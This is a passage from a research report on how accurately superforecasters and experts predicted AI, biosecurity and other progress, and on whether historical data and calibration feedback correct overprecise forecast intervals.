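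Participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured.

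Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy was comparable to the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Specialist knowledge did help on the AI questions, where experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

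The writer Benjamin Todd found much the same ordering when he scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, for example, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The median was far too late, but a researcher with a very wide distribution could still have given 2026 a reasonable probability.

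Todd also published some intervals of his own. He had joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes. By his count, three outcomes were within his intervals and two were outside. Both misses were much too slow:

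- For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI systems reached 94% by September.
- For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026. AI systems had reached 53% a year early.

Two of the three successes are forecasts for the end of 2026, of AI companies' revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, so they had not resolved when Todd wrote in October. That leaves one success, on the share of work tasks done with AI help, and two misses. If these were 90% intervals on independent questions, a calibrated person would miss at least two of three only 3% of the time. But the two misses were on benchmarks that measure related abilities, so this result is weak evidence about even one person's spread.

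His explanation for the misses involves both the centre and the spread of his forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between. Suppose one trend leads to a score of 20% and the other to 60%. Someone who can't choose between them might reasonably give a median of 40%, but an interval of 30% to 50% would exclude both. A median chosen as a compromise doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the interval still has to cover both possibilities.

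Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 online survey respondents with the results for 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were close on a test of machine-learning research and slightly too high on a programming benchmark, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. They also predicted that three AI companies would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

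A few forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. These comparisons concern single predictions, so again they test only the centre of the forecasters' distributions. Todd notes that the scenario describes what its writers thought most likely, which may differ from their median.

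### Virology tests and laboratory work

Two studies of biological risk found errors in opposite directions. The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), collected predictions about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected that an LLM would not match a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments until after 2030. When the researchers tested existing models, they found that LLMs had already matched such a team.

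OpenAI's o3 was the model that matched the virologists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Of the experts who responded, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But few of these qualifications concerned the pace of AI progress, which the question was really about.

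The group's median forecast was at least five years too late. It is unknown whether individual experts also gave intervals that were too narrow. An expert with a median of 2032 might have given an interval of 2025 to 2050, which would have included the right answer, or 2029 to 2036, which would not.

The second study concerned practical laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use LLMs. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

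Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted these shares:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, and expected LLMs to help. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. But there were so few forecasters that the ranking is uncertain, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

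An analyst estimating uplift would care about the gap between the columns as well as their levels. The superforecasters' medians imply that LLMs would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The study found no measurable uplift, so the virologists were closer on proportional uplift even though they badly overestimated the baseline.

The trial's percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77. Four out of 77 is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 1% to 13%, so LLMs might have helped somewhat without the trial detecting it. But the overall median of 27% and the superforecasters' 16% were both clearly too high.

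Parry and colleagues collected quantiles from each forecaster and scored them on 12 questions. They report medians and a ranking, which show a biased centre but don't show how often individual intervals contained the true answer. Calculating these hit rates from the same data would directly test for overprecision among experts on AI risk.

Across the two studies, experts underestimated how well LLMs would do on a written test and overestimated how much LLMs would help beginners in a laboratory. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, it is hard to correct experts' forecasts by shifting them all the same way. Someone who raised the experts' forecasts for the laboratory trial, based on the results of the written test, would have made those forecasts less accurate.

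### From capability questions to catastrophe estimates

In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions did not identify the people whose estimates of catastrophe deserve most trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

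Accuracy could still be relevant despite this result. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have been significant. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real relationship look weaker. A near-zero correlation only means that accurate forecasters did not lean towards high or low estimates. They could still have better reasons for their estimates.

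The forecasters in the laboratory study also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3%, compared with 0.18% among the 15 who had been most accurate on the scored questions. The two medians differ far less than the forecasts within each group. A quarter of all the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Among the 15 most accurate, the lowest quarter gave 0.01% or less and the highest quarter gave 0.725% or more.

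After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the estimates moved closer together. This is a fall in disagreement rather than in spread, and it may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions.

Their answers to hypothetical questions suggest why the estimates moved so little. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices in a future trial succeeded at the core tasks, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold difference in laboratory success therefore changed the median about fourfold. Most of the 200-fold disagreement must come from questions that better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't settle, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak or how often laboratories have accidents.

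Short-term results can still expose a wrong assumption behind a catastrophe estimate. In the earlier biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs matched the top virologists. Most respondents thought that was years away, so they probably gave the possibility little weight in the 0.3% estimate. By their own reasoning, the estimate should have been several times higher once test results showed that LLMs had reached that level. But nobody has checked the reasoning that links the test to an epidemic, and the laboratory trial suggests that a high test score may overstate how much an LLM would help a novice in practice.

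## Does showing people historical data change the spread they state?

An analyst can show people historical data before asking for a forecast, such as past values of the quantity or a base rate for similar events. In the most carefully measured experiments, showing people a single historical figure moved the centre of their distributions closer to the true value but did not change the width. People became better calibrated because their estimates were more accurate, not because they judged their own uncertainty better. Few researchers have measured how a full record of past values affects spread. In one experiment with software teams, thinking about the record made the intervals narrower when it should have made them wider.

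### How wide a forecast from past data should be

Suppose someone knows a quantity only from its last five yearly values, which average 100 and have a standard deviation of 10. In a forecast of the next value, year-to-year variation contributes a variance of 10², or 100. The average of five values is only an estimate of the long-run mean, which adds a variance of 100/5, or 20. The total variance is 120, so the standard deviation of the forecast is about 11.

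The standard deviation of 10 is an estimate too, and five values could easily make it too low. Statisticians allow for this by replacing 1.645, the normal multiplier for a 90% interval, with a larger number from Student's t distribution, which is 2.132 for five values. Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, give the full formula for normally distributed values:

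mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the past values and n is their number. Under the square root, the 1 represents variation in the outcomes and the 1/n represents uncertainty about their mean. In the example, the 90% interval extends 2.132 × 10 × √1.2, or about 23, on each side of 100.

A forecaster who treats the five values as a perfect guide would extend the interval by only 1.645 × 10, or about 16. Most of the difference comes from doubt about the standard deviation, since doubt about the mean alone would raise 16 only to 18. The error matters most when the record is short:

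| Past values, with a standard deviation of 10 | Correct 90% interval | Hit rate if the forecaster uses ±16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±34 | 71% |
| 5 | ±23 | 79% |
| 10 | ±19 | 85% |
| 50 | ±17 | 89% |

How the data should change a person's spread depends on what they believed before. Someone who knew almost nothing about the quantity and would have said 100 ± 60 should move most of the way towards ±23. Someone who thought it hardly changed from year to year and would have said 100 ± 5 should give a wider interval after seeing the five values. To judge whether people have used the data well, researchers therefore need to know how wide the distributions should be, as well as how their width changed.

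### Measuring concentration

Soll and colleagues solved this problem by asking about quantities whose real distribution they knew, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Participants assigned probabilities to bins, and the researchers calculated how concentrated these probabilities were. They didn't use the standard deviation because the outer bins were open-ended ("greater than" some value), so it would have depended on guesses about the values inside them.

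The measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. The researchers rank a person's bins from most to least likely and plot the running total of probability as each bin is added. If J is the area under this curve and N is the number of bins, then

concentration = N/(N − 1) × (2J − 1).

Concentration is 0 if every bin has the same probability and 1 if a single bin has all of it.

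Suppose a person gives 50% to commutes of 20–40 minutes, 30% to shorter ones and 20% to longer ones. The running totals are 50%, 80% and 100%, and the concentration is 0.3. In reality, 30% of commutes take 20–40 minutes, 50% are shorter and 20% are longer. The real distribution also has a concentration of 0.3, so the person is right about how much commuting times vary. But adding up the real shares in the person's order gives running totals of 30%, 80% and 100%, so the person's accuracy justifies a concentration of only 0.1.

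A person is overprecise when their stated concentration is higher than the justified one. Half the gap equals the average excess of stated probability over the real share for the person's top bin, top two bins and so on. Here the stated concentration is 0.3 and the justified one is 0.1. The excess is 20 percentage points for the top bin and zero for the top two, so the average is 10 points, which is half of 0.3 − 0.1.

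Concentration ignores where the bins lie, so it doesn't quite measure width. Someone who splits the probability between the lowest and highest bins has the same concentration as someone who splits it between two neighbouring ones. Concentration also depends on the number of bins, so Soll and colleagues kept that number constant for each topic.

### Learning the median or the most common value

In the first experiment, 594 online participants answered questions about commuting times, education, home prices, household incomes and daily high temperatures in large American cities. A randomly chosen group learned the median for each question, such as the median household income in Cleveland. Soll and colleagues expected this group to give more concentrated distributions because they had less to be unsure about.

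| | Stated concentration | Justified concentration | Real concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the median | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.403 |
| With the median | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.406 |

People who knew the median stated almost the same concentration as those who didn't, but their justified concentration was higher because they placed their probability more accurately. Their excess confidence averaged about 8 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. The effect was clearest for home prices, where knowing the median raised the justified concentration from 0.243 to 0.340 while the stated concentration stayed near 0.47.

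Stated and real concentration were close on average partly because errors on different topics cancelled out. Without the median, people thought that incomes were more concentrated than they are (0.418 stated, 0.282 real) and that temperatures were less concentrated than they are (0.514 stated, 0.600 real). Seeing the median hardly changed either belief. People could not have learned much about concentration from it, because a median does not show how far values lie from it.

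One possible explanation is that people didn't think about their own ignorance, because each group saw only one version of the questions. The second experiment therefore made changes in knowledge obvious. Its 672 participants answered two rounds of three questions. Some were told the most common bin in both rounds, some in neither, and some in only one. Those whose help started or stopped between rounds were told so. The researchers also asked for "confidence" in each bin instead of its "chances", because people associate "confidence" with their own knowledge.

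Gaining or losing the information still had no measurable effect on stated concentration. People who lost it did not spread their probability more widely, even though they had just been told they would have less information. The information again improved calibration by making people's answers more accurate. In the first round, the gap between stated and justified concentration was 0.230 without information about the most common bin and 0.159 with it. In the second round, the gap was 0.220 without it and 0.132 with it. The information reduced overprecision, measured as average excess confidence, from about 11 percentage points to 7 or 8.

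### Why the spread stayed the same

The third experiment tested whether people understand that doubt about a distribution should make their own probabilities less concentrated. All 960 participants had passed a short mathematics quiz. One group estimated the percentage of people in whichever of five bins held the most people. The other group picked the bin they thought held the most people and gave the chance that a randomly chosen person would be in it.

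Only the second answer should depend on whether the person has picked the right bin. Suppose you think the most common bin contains 40% of commuters, you are 60% sure you picked it, and your bin contains 20% if you are wrong. The chance that a random commuter is in your bin is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20%, or 32%. If you were certain you had picked the right bin, the chance would be 40%, which is the maximum.

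The two groups gave nearly the same answers on average. The first group put the share in the most common bin at 42.4%, close to the actual 41.0%. The second group put the chance of being in the chosen bin at 41.0%, but the bins they chose contained only 28.0%, so they were too confident by 13 percentage points.

Half the participants also rated how confident they were that they had identified the most common bin, or could do so. Among those who were not at all confident, people who picked a bin gave estimates 14 percentage points lower than people who estimated the largest share, which is the right direction. Among those who were extremely confident, people who picked a bin gave estimates 15 points higher, which is illogical because no bin can contain more than the largest share. People seem to average their certainty about the bin with the share they think it contains. Someone who is 90%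 sure of the bin and thinks it contains 40% would get 65% from a simple average, when the right answer is at most 40%.

So people did take account of their ignorance, but they combined it incorrectly with the variation in outcomes. The low answers of unsure people and the high answers of confident people cancelled out, so the two groups' averages hardly differed. This is a reason to doubt that just reminding experts of what they don't know will correct their spread. Soll and colleagues tried such a prompt, and it had no effect on the average answer.

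The participants were members of the public, and the researchers leave open whether specialists who are used to assessing risk make the same mistake. A larger limitation for risk analysis is that participants saw only one summary figure for each question, a median, and no record of past values. Unlike a median, a record can show how much a quantity varies, which gives people a reason to change their spread.

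### Seeing a record of past values

Some evidence suggests that seeing historical data reduces overprecision. Soll and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Camilleri and Newell found less overprecision when people learned from experience than from a description, and Budescu and Du found less when investors forecast from a series of past values than when people answered general-knowledge questions. Soll and colleagues suggest that seeing data directly encourages people to think about how outcomes vary. Their own results suggest that this should reduce overprecision but not remove it.

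People shown historical data may still misjudge how much it varies. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 business students time series that differed in trend and randomness. The students adjusted their best forecasts for randomness much as a simple regression does, but they adjusted the width of their intervals too little. The trend, however, strongly influenced their intervals.

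Université Laval's *Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger, et Marius Sossou publieront* (2018) summarises an experiment that distinguished between how people learn from data and how they turn what they learn into a forecast. Participants knew which distributions might be producing the outcomes, but not which one was. As they watched outcomes, they sometimes stated how likely each distribution was to be the true one and how likely each future outcome was.

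About 65% of participants correctly weighted the possible distributions by their own stated uncertainty. Another 22% gave forecasts close to the single distribution they thought most likely, which usually makes the spread too narrow. For example, if two equally likely distributions are centred on 20 and 40, each with a standard deviation of 5, the correct forecast has a standard deviation of 11.2, but someone who uses only one of them will state 5.

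Most people therefore managed the step that many of Soll and colleagues' participants failed at, probably because Bellemare, Kröger and Sossou gave them a list of possible distributions and asked for the probability of each. Someone estimating commuting times has to imagine the alternatives. An analyst could copy this approach by asking experts to name several possible long-run averages and give each a probability before forecasting next year's value, although the experiment didn't test that on open-ended questions.

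The participants were worse at learning from what they saw. On average, they gave too much weight to their initial uncertainty and too little to new outcomes, so they remained unsure of the true distribution for longer than they should have. When people have a long record of data, this error makes the distributions they state too wide. It may explain why the students in the simulated clinic described earlier were much too uncertain after 25 days of data.

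### Using a record of past errors

A forecaster who has made similar estimates before can use their past errors to work out how wide the next interval should be. Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested this on estimates of the hours of work needed for software tasks. They calculated each past error as the actual hours minus the estimated hours, divided by the smaller of the two, so that an estimate three times too high and one three times too low would have errors of the same size.

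To make a 90% interval, the method takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the past errors and applies them to the new estimate. If these quantiles are −0.5 and 1.5 and the new estimate is 100 hours, the interval runs from 100/1.5 to 100 × 2.5, or 67 to 250 hours. It extends further above the estimate than below it because earlier estimates were usually too low. On a set of 145 completed software tasks, 90% intervals made this way contained the actual value 85% of the time, and 60% intervals did so 58% of the time.

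Jørgensen and Sjøberg then compared the method with the judgement of 13 experienced software professionals. Each began with data on five completed tasks, estimated ten more, and learned the actual hours after each one. On the last five tasks, the professionals' own 90% intervals contained the actual hours 68% of the time and had a median width of 1.3 times the estimate. Intervals calculated from the same people's earlier errors contained the actual hours 82% of the time and had a median width of 2.8 times the estimate. The professionals had seen all the errors used in the calculation, but they did not widen their intervals nearly as much as those errors justified.

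The professionals' judgement was still useful. When the researchers lowered the calculated intervals' confidence level until they also had a 68% hit rate, their median width was 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the professionals' intervals. People apparently had some idea of which estimates were less certain, and a formula that applies the same errors to every task can't reflect that. It might be better to widen people's own intervals than to replace them. But the researchers compared only five tasks, chosen for convenience, so the exact widths may not apply to other work.

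In a second experiment, recalling past errors made intervals narrower. In *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at a Norwegian company to estimate the work needed for a web-based system. The teams also gave a minimum and maximum they were "almost sure" would contain the actual figure. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far off estimates for similar projects had been.

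| Average, as a percentage of the team's best estimate | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams without the recall step | 71% | 150% |
| Nine teams that recalled past errors | 88% | 146% |

The teams that recalled past errors raised the minimum, which was reasonable because they remembered hardly any projects that had taken much less work than expected. They also recalled that about a third of similar projects had overrun by more than 50%, but their average maximum allowed for an overrun of only 46%. Jørgensen and Moløkken calculated that, for seven of the nine teams, the recalled errors implied a maximum of about 200% of the estimate. One team said that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimated work, yet set its maximum at 120%.

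Teams used the historical data to raise their minimums but mostly ignored the data that should have raised their maximums, so the average interval shrank from 79 to 58 percentage points. Jørgensen and Moløkken offer two main explanations. Teams may have thought they were better than the earlier estimators, and they may have wanted to appear skilled. In an earlier study, managers had rated developers who gave narrow intervals as more competent, even after learning that the intervals were strongly overconfident. The groups were small, and no team carried out the project, so hit rates could not be measured. Still, the result is a warning for risk analysis, where the upper end of the distribution usually matters most.

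### Base rates for a single event

For a yes-or-no event, the historical data may be a single base rate. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003), 55 students estimated the chance that they would make an error in each of two spreadsheets before building them. Half of them first learned that 80% of earlier students had made an error on one task and 40% on the other. Their average estimate was 56%, compared with 37% for students who did not see these rates.

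Seeing the base rates seems to have made the students less confident in general, rather than leading them to adjust towards each rate. Those who saw the rates put their own chance of an error 20 percentage points higher for the task with the 80% error rate and 19 points higher for the task with the 40% rate. For the easier task, their estimate was 53%, above the 40% rate they had just read.

The warning also seemed to improve the students' work. Of those who had seen the base rates, 25% got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the other group. But the warning's effect on confidence faded. After finishing, the students who had seen the base rates put their chance of an error at 43% and the other group put theirs at 31%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Panko suggests that finding and fixing some mistakes along the way makes people more confident that none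 are left.

### What surveys measure

Economists have shown historical data to much larger groups, but most of their results concern best guesses or disagreement between people, not the spread each person states. Armona, Fuster and Zafar (2016), in *Home Price Expectations and Behavior*, told some American households how much local home prices had risen over the past year. On average, people raised their forecast for the next year by 0.20 percentage points for each point by which they had underestimated the past rise. In actual prices, an extra point of growth in one year was associated with an extra 0.53 points in the next, so people moved their best guesses in the right direction but not far enough.

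Historical data can also bring people's forecasts closer together. In *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*, Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 2,000 customers of a German online bank. Some thought shares tend to rise after a good year, while more than half thought they tend to fall. A randomly chosen half of the customers then saw historical figures showing that one year's return does very little to predict the next. Their forecasts for the coming year became less dispersed.

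This happened when the researchers chose the data and showed everyone in the group the same kind of evidence. In *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Fuster, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2019), people instead chose which information to buy before forecasting home prices. They used the information they bought but disagreed about which kind was best, so making it cheaper did not reduce the disagreement between their forecasts. If experts each consult their own favourite dataset before an elicitation, their forecasts may not converge either.

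Neither result shows whether individual investors or households became more certain. Finding out requires a survey that collects a distribution from each person before and after showing the data. Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, used a suitable design. American investors assigned probabilities to bins for future share returns, so each person's standard deviation could be calculated. Some investors then learned about past growth in company earnings, and everyone stated their expectations again. The study's main findings are about how expected returns affect investment, but the same method could show how historical data changes the spread each expert states for AI risk.

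### Short records and a changing world

Records of the harms that matter for AI risk are often short. The FBI's figures for ransomware losses from 2023 to 2025, for example, are only three values. The formula for past data, applied to them on a logarithmic scale, gives a 90% interval for 2026 of about $2 million to $410 million. If a forecaster assumes the three years show exactly how losses vary, the interval is about $8 million to $105 million. The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave a similar interval, $7.5 million to $120 million, which looked wide beside the three figures.

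A simpler check requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If yearly values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, next year's value is as likely as any of the earlier ones to be the highest or the lowest. With n past values, the chance that it falls between the lowest and highest so far is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That chance is only 50% for three years of ransomware losses, and reaching 90% takes 19 years of data. An expert may have good reasons for a narrower interval than the record alone supports, such as knowledge of how criminal groups or the FBI's reporting have changed, but the analyst should ask what those reasons are.

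Both calculations also assume that the process producing the values stays the same. A record from before capable AI can help set the baseline in a cyber risk model, but AI may have changed the process since, and that uncertainty adds variance. In the example of five past values with a standard deviation of 10, the variance was 100 for yearly variation and 20 for doubt about the mean. Suppose the forecaster also thinks AI could shift the mean in either direction, by an amount with a standard deviation of 15. This adds 225, for a total variance of 345. Leaving aside doubt about the standard deviations, the 90% interval grows from ±18 to ±31.

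Using fifty values from before the change instead of five would cut the variance due to uncertainty about the old mean from 20 to 2, but would narrow the interval only from ±31 to ±30. If the forecaster expects AI to increase the harm, the centre of the distribution should move up as well.

None of these experiments tested how people respond to a record that may be out of date. Soll and colleagues' results suggest that experts who see an old base rate will centre their distributions closer to it without allowing enough for their doubts about whether it still applies. The figures in Soll and colleagues' experiments were accurate and current, so centring distributions closer to them improved calibration. If AI has moved the true value far from the old base rate, doing the same could make calibration worse.

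## Does telling people how they scored change their spread?

Someone who learns that half of their 90% intervals missed the true value can make the next ones wider. In most training studies, people became less overprecise but rarely widened their intervals enough. They seem to have learned mainly to be less confident in general, and only sometimes to judge which answers were most uncertain. A general drop in confidence improves the intervals of people who are overprecise but worsens those of people who are not.

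### What a score can teach

An analyst can tell people the true value after each answer, tell them their hit rate over many answers, or advise them to widen their intervals regardless of how they did. Only the true values show whether someone's best guesses tend to be too high or too low. Suppose five of a person's ten 90% intervals miss. If all five true values lie above the intervals, the person's best guesses are probably too low, and they should raise their guesses as well as widen the intervals. If three lie above and two below, widening is probably enough. The hit rate is 50% in both cases.

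Telling people the true values gives them the most information, but they have to work out their hit rate for themselves, and few do. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of early research, cites Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that people don't naturally group events by the probability they gave them. Without doing this, people don't notice when only half of their 90% predictions come true. People also remember their predictions as better than they were. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that later happened, and lower ones to events that did not.

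Hit rates avoid these problems, but it takes many answers to measure them reliably. On ten questions, a person whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time in the long run has a 15% chance of getting nine or ten hits and looking well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated person has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer, and might then widen intervals that were already right.

### Training with advice to widen

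Alpert and Raiffa (1969), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, tested Harvard students, most of them from the business school. The students gave five quantiles for each of ten quantities, including the 1% and 99% quantiles, which form a 98% interval. They then received a long report explaining the results, with an appeal to move their extreme quantiles further apart, and answered ten new questions.

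Two other teams ran longer courses and gave feedback on calibration after every session. Schaefer and Borcherding trained 22 students over four sessions, while Pickhardt and Wallace trained two groups over five and six sessions. Lichtenstein and colleagues report these results:

| | True values outside the 98% interval, before and after | True values inside the middle 50%, before and after |
|---|---|---|
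| Alpert and Raiffa, business students | 39%, 23% | 33%, 44% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, students from other departments | 21%, 9% | 36%, 43% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding | 39%, 12% | 23%, 38% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 32%, 20% | 39%, 49% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 46%, 24% | 30%, 45% |
| Perfect calibration | 2% | 50% |

If the business students' errors were normally distributed and their best guesses were equally good both times, their 98% intervals became about 1.4 times as wide. The intervals would have had to become 2.7 times as wide to be calibrated. The appeal had asked the students to push out the extremes, but the middle halves of their distributions also widened by a factor of about 1.4.

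The second set of questions concerned new quantities, so the students could not have learned the answers. Wider distributions are therefore a more likely explanation than better centres. But every group that answered twice received both the feedback and the appeal, so the study can't show which of them worked, or rule out that the second set was easier.

Rewards made little difference. Pickhardt and Wallace found that neither course credit nor feedback from a scoring rule changed the number of misses.

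### True values without advice

People who see only the true values seem to learn less. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who forecast attendance for 175 films or double features at two local cinemas and received the results throughout. The middle halves of the expert's distributions contained 37% of the results. In more than a year of forecasting, the expert's calibration showed signs of improving only in the first few days.

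Simple feedback works better when the questions resemble one another. Winman and Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden and, after each answer, told some of them whether it was right. The people who got this feedback stopped being overconfident during the experiment, while the rest remained overconfident. Keren found no such effect with unrelated general-knowledge questions.

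Two online experiments published in 2022 tested the effect of feedback on inflation forecasts. Participants saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 anonymised countries and forecast the next year's figure. They also gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true value. In the first experiment, one group learned the true value after each of the first ten countries. Neither that group nor the comparison group received feedback on the last ten.

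Both groups' forecasts were too high on average. Feedback almost halved the average overestimate but also made the forecasts more scattered, so their average distance from the true value did not change.

Participants overestimated the chance that their forecasts were within 20% of the true value by about 28 percentage points on average. Feedback reduced this overestimate by about nine points in the first experiment and five in the second. Because the 20% range was fixed, lower confidence in it implies a wider distribution. For example, if someone's distribution is normal and centred on their forecast, a drop in confidence from 70% to 61% means the standard deviation has risen by about a fifth.

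The improvements lasted through the ten countries without feedback, which suggests that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they expected to see the result. Part of the gap in the first experiment arose because people who never received feedback grew more confident as they went along. The task stayed the same throughout, so the study shows a gain on new cases but doesn't show whether it extends to new topics.

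In the second experiment, 388 people received different amounts of feedback. Two rounds worked as well as ten, and feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount whether a country's inflation was easy or hard to forecast. This suggests that people quickly learned that they were too confident but did not learn which forecasts were difficult. Even after feedback, their probabilities had an average Brier score of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

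### Learning which answers are uncertain

Widening every interval by the same factor can correct a hit rate, but it makes some intervals wider than they need to be. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 5 on a steady series and 20 on a noisy one. The table compares three ways of setting 90% intervals:

| | Steady series | Noisy series | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow overall | ±16 (hit rate over 99%) | ±16 (58%) | 79% |
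| Both widened equally | ±26 (nearly 100%) | ±26 (80%) | 90% |
| Each matched to its noise | ±8 (90%) | ±33 (90%) | 90% |

The matched intervals are narrower on average than the equally widened ones, and they are calibrated for both series. The forecaster has to narrow one interval and double the width of the other to produce them.

Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, found evidence that people can learn this from feedback. Participants gave ranges for the next values of time series, with a probability that each range would contain the true value. After feedback, they did the same for new series and could change the probability as well as the range. The series differed in noise, trend and display scale.

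Participants were overconfident at first and significantly better calibrated after feedback, without resorting to extremely wide ranges and very high probabilities. Bolger and Önkal-Atay conclude that the improvement came mainly from learning to judge how noisy each series was, which improved the spread of the ranges rather than their centre. The improvement carried over to new series, but these were of the same kind.

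### Does training carry over to other subjects?

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The analysts practised on general-knowledge questions, saw the correct answers and their hit rates, and learned techniques for checking their intervals. In one technique, they chose between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and winning it on a wheel whose chance of paying out equalled their stated confidence. Someone who prefers the wheel should widen the interval. In another, they assumed their answer was wrong and tried to explain why.

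On the tests, the analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of large cities. Most of the practice questions had been on other subjects. The published averages and test statistics imply that the share of intervals containing the true population rose from roughly 40% to about 75%. The analysts answered 80% of true-or-false questions about city sizes correctly before the course and 76% after it, so they had not learned more about cities, and most of the gain must have come from wider intervals.

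On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course, and the training made them more so. Analysts who improved more on intervals did not tend to improve more on these questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without improving their ability to judge how much they knew. Most analysts took the second test within days of finishing, so the study provides little evidence about how long the gain lasts. It also had no untrained group for comparison.

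Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) also found limited transfer in an earlier experiment. They gave people detailed feedback on their probabilities after each session of 200 general-knowledge questions. Almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training, so advising everyone to be less confident would have made some participants' probabilities worse.

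### Feedback on a professional record

Most of these experiments used questions invented for research, but *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011) studied 21 managers who forecast monthly sales of individual products for a pharmaceutical company. Each manager received a forecast from a statistical program and could adjust it. In September 2007, the company brought the managers to its headquarters, showed them how they had been adjusting the forecasts and how accurate they had been, and explained how the program worked.

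Before the meeting, the managers' forecasts averaged 15% above the program's. Over the next three months, the gap fell to 7%. On average, the managers went from being slightly less accurate than the program to slightly more accurate. But when Legerstee and Franses measured errors relative to each product's sales, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

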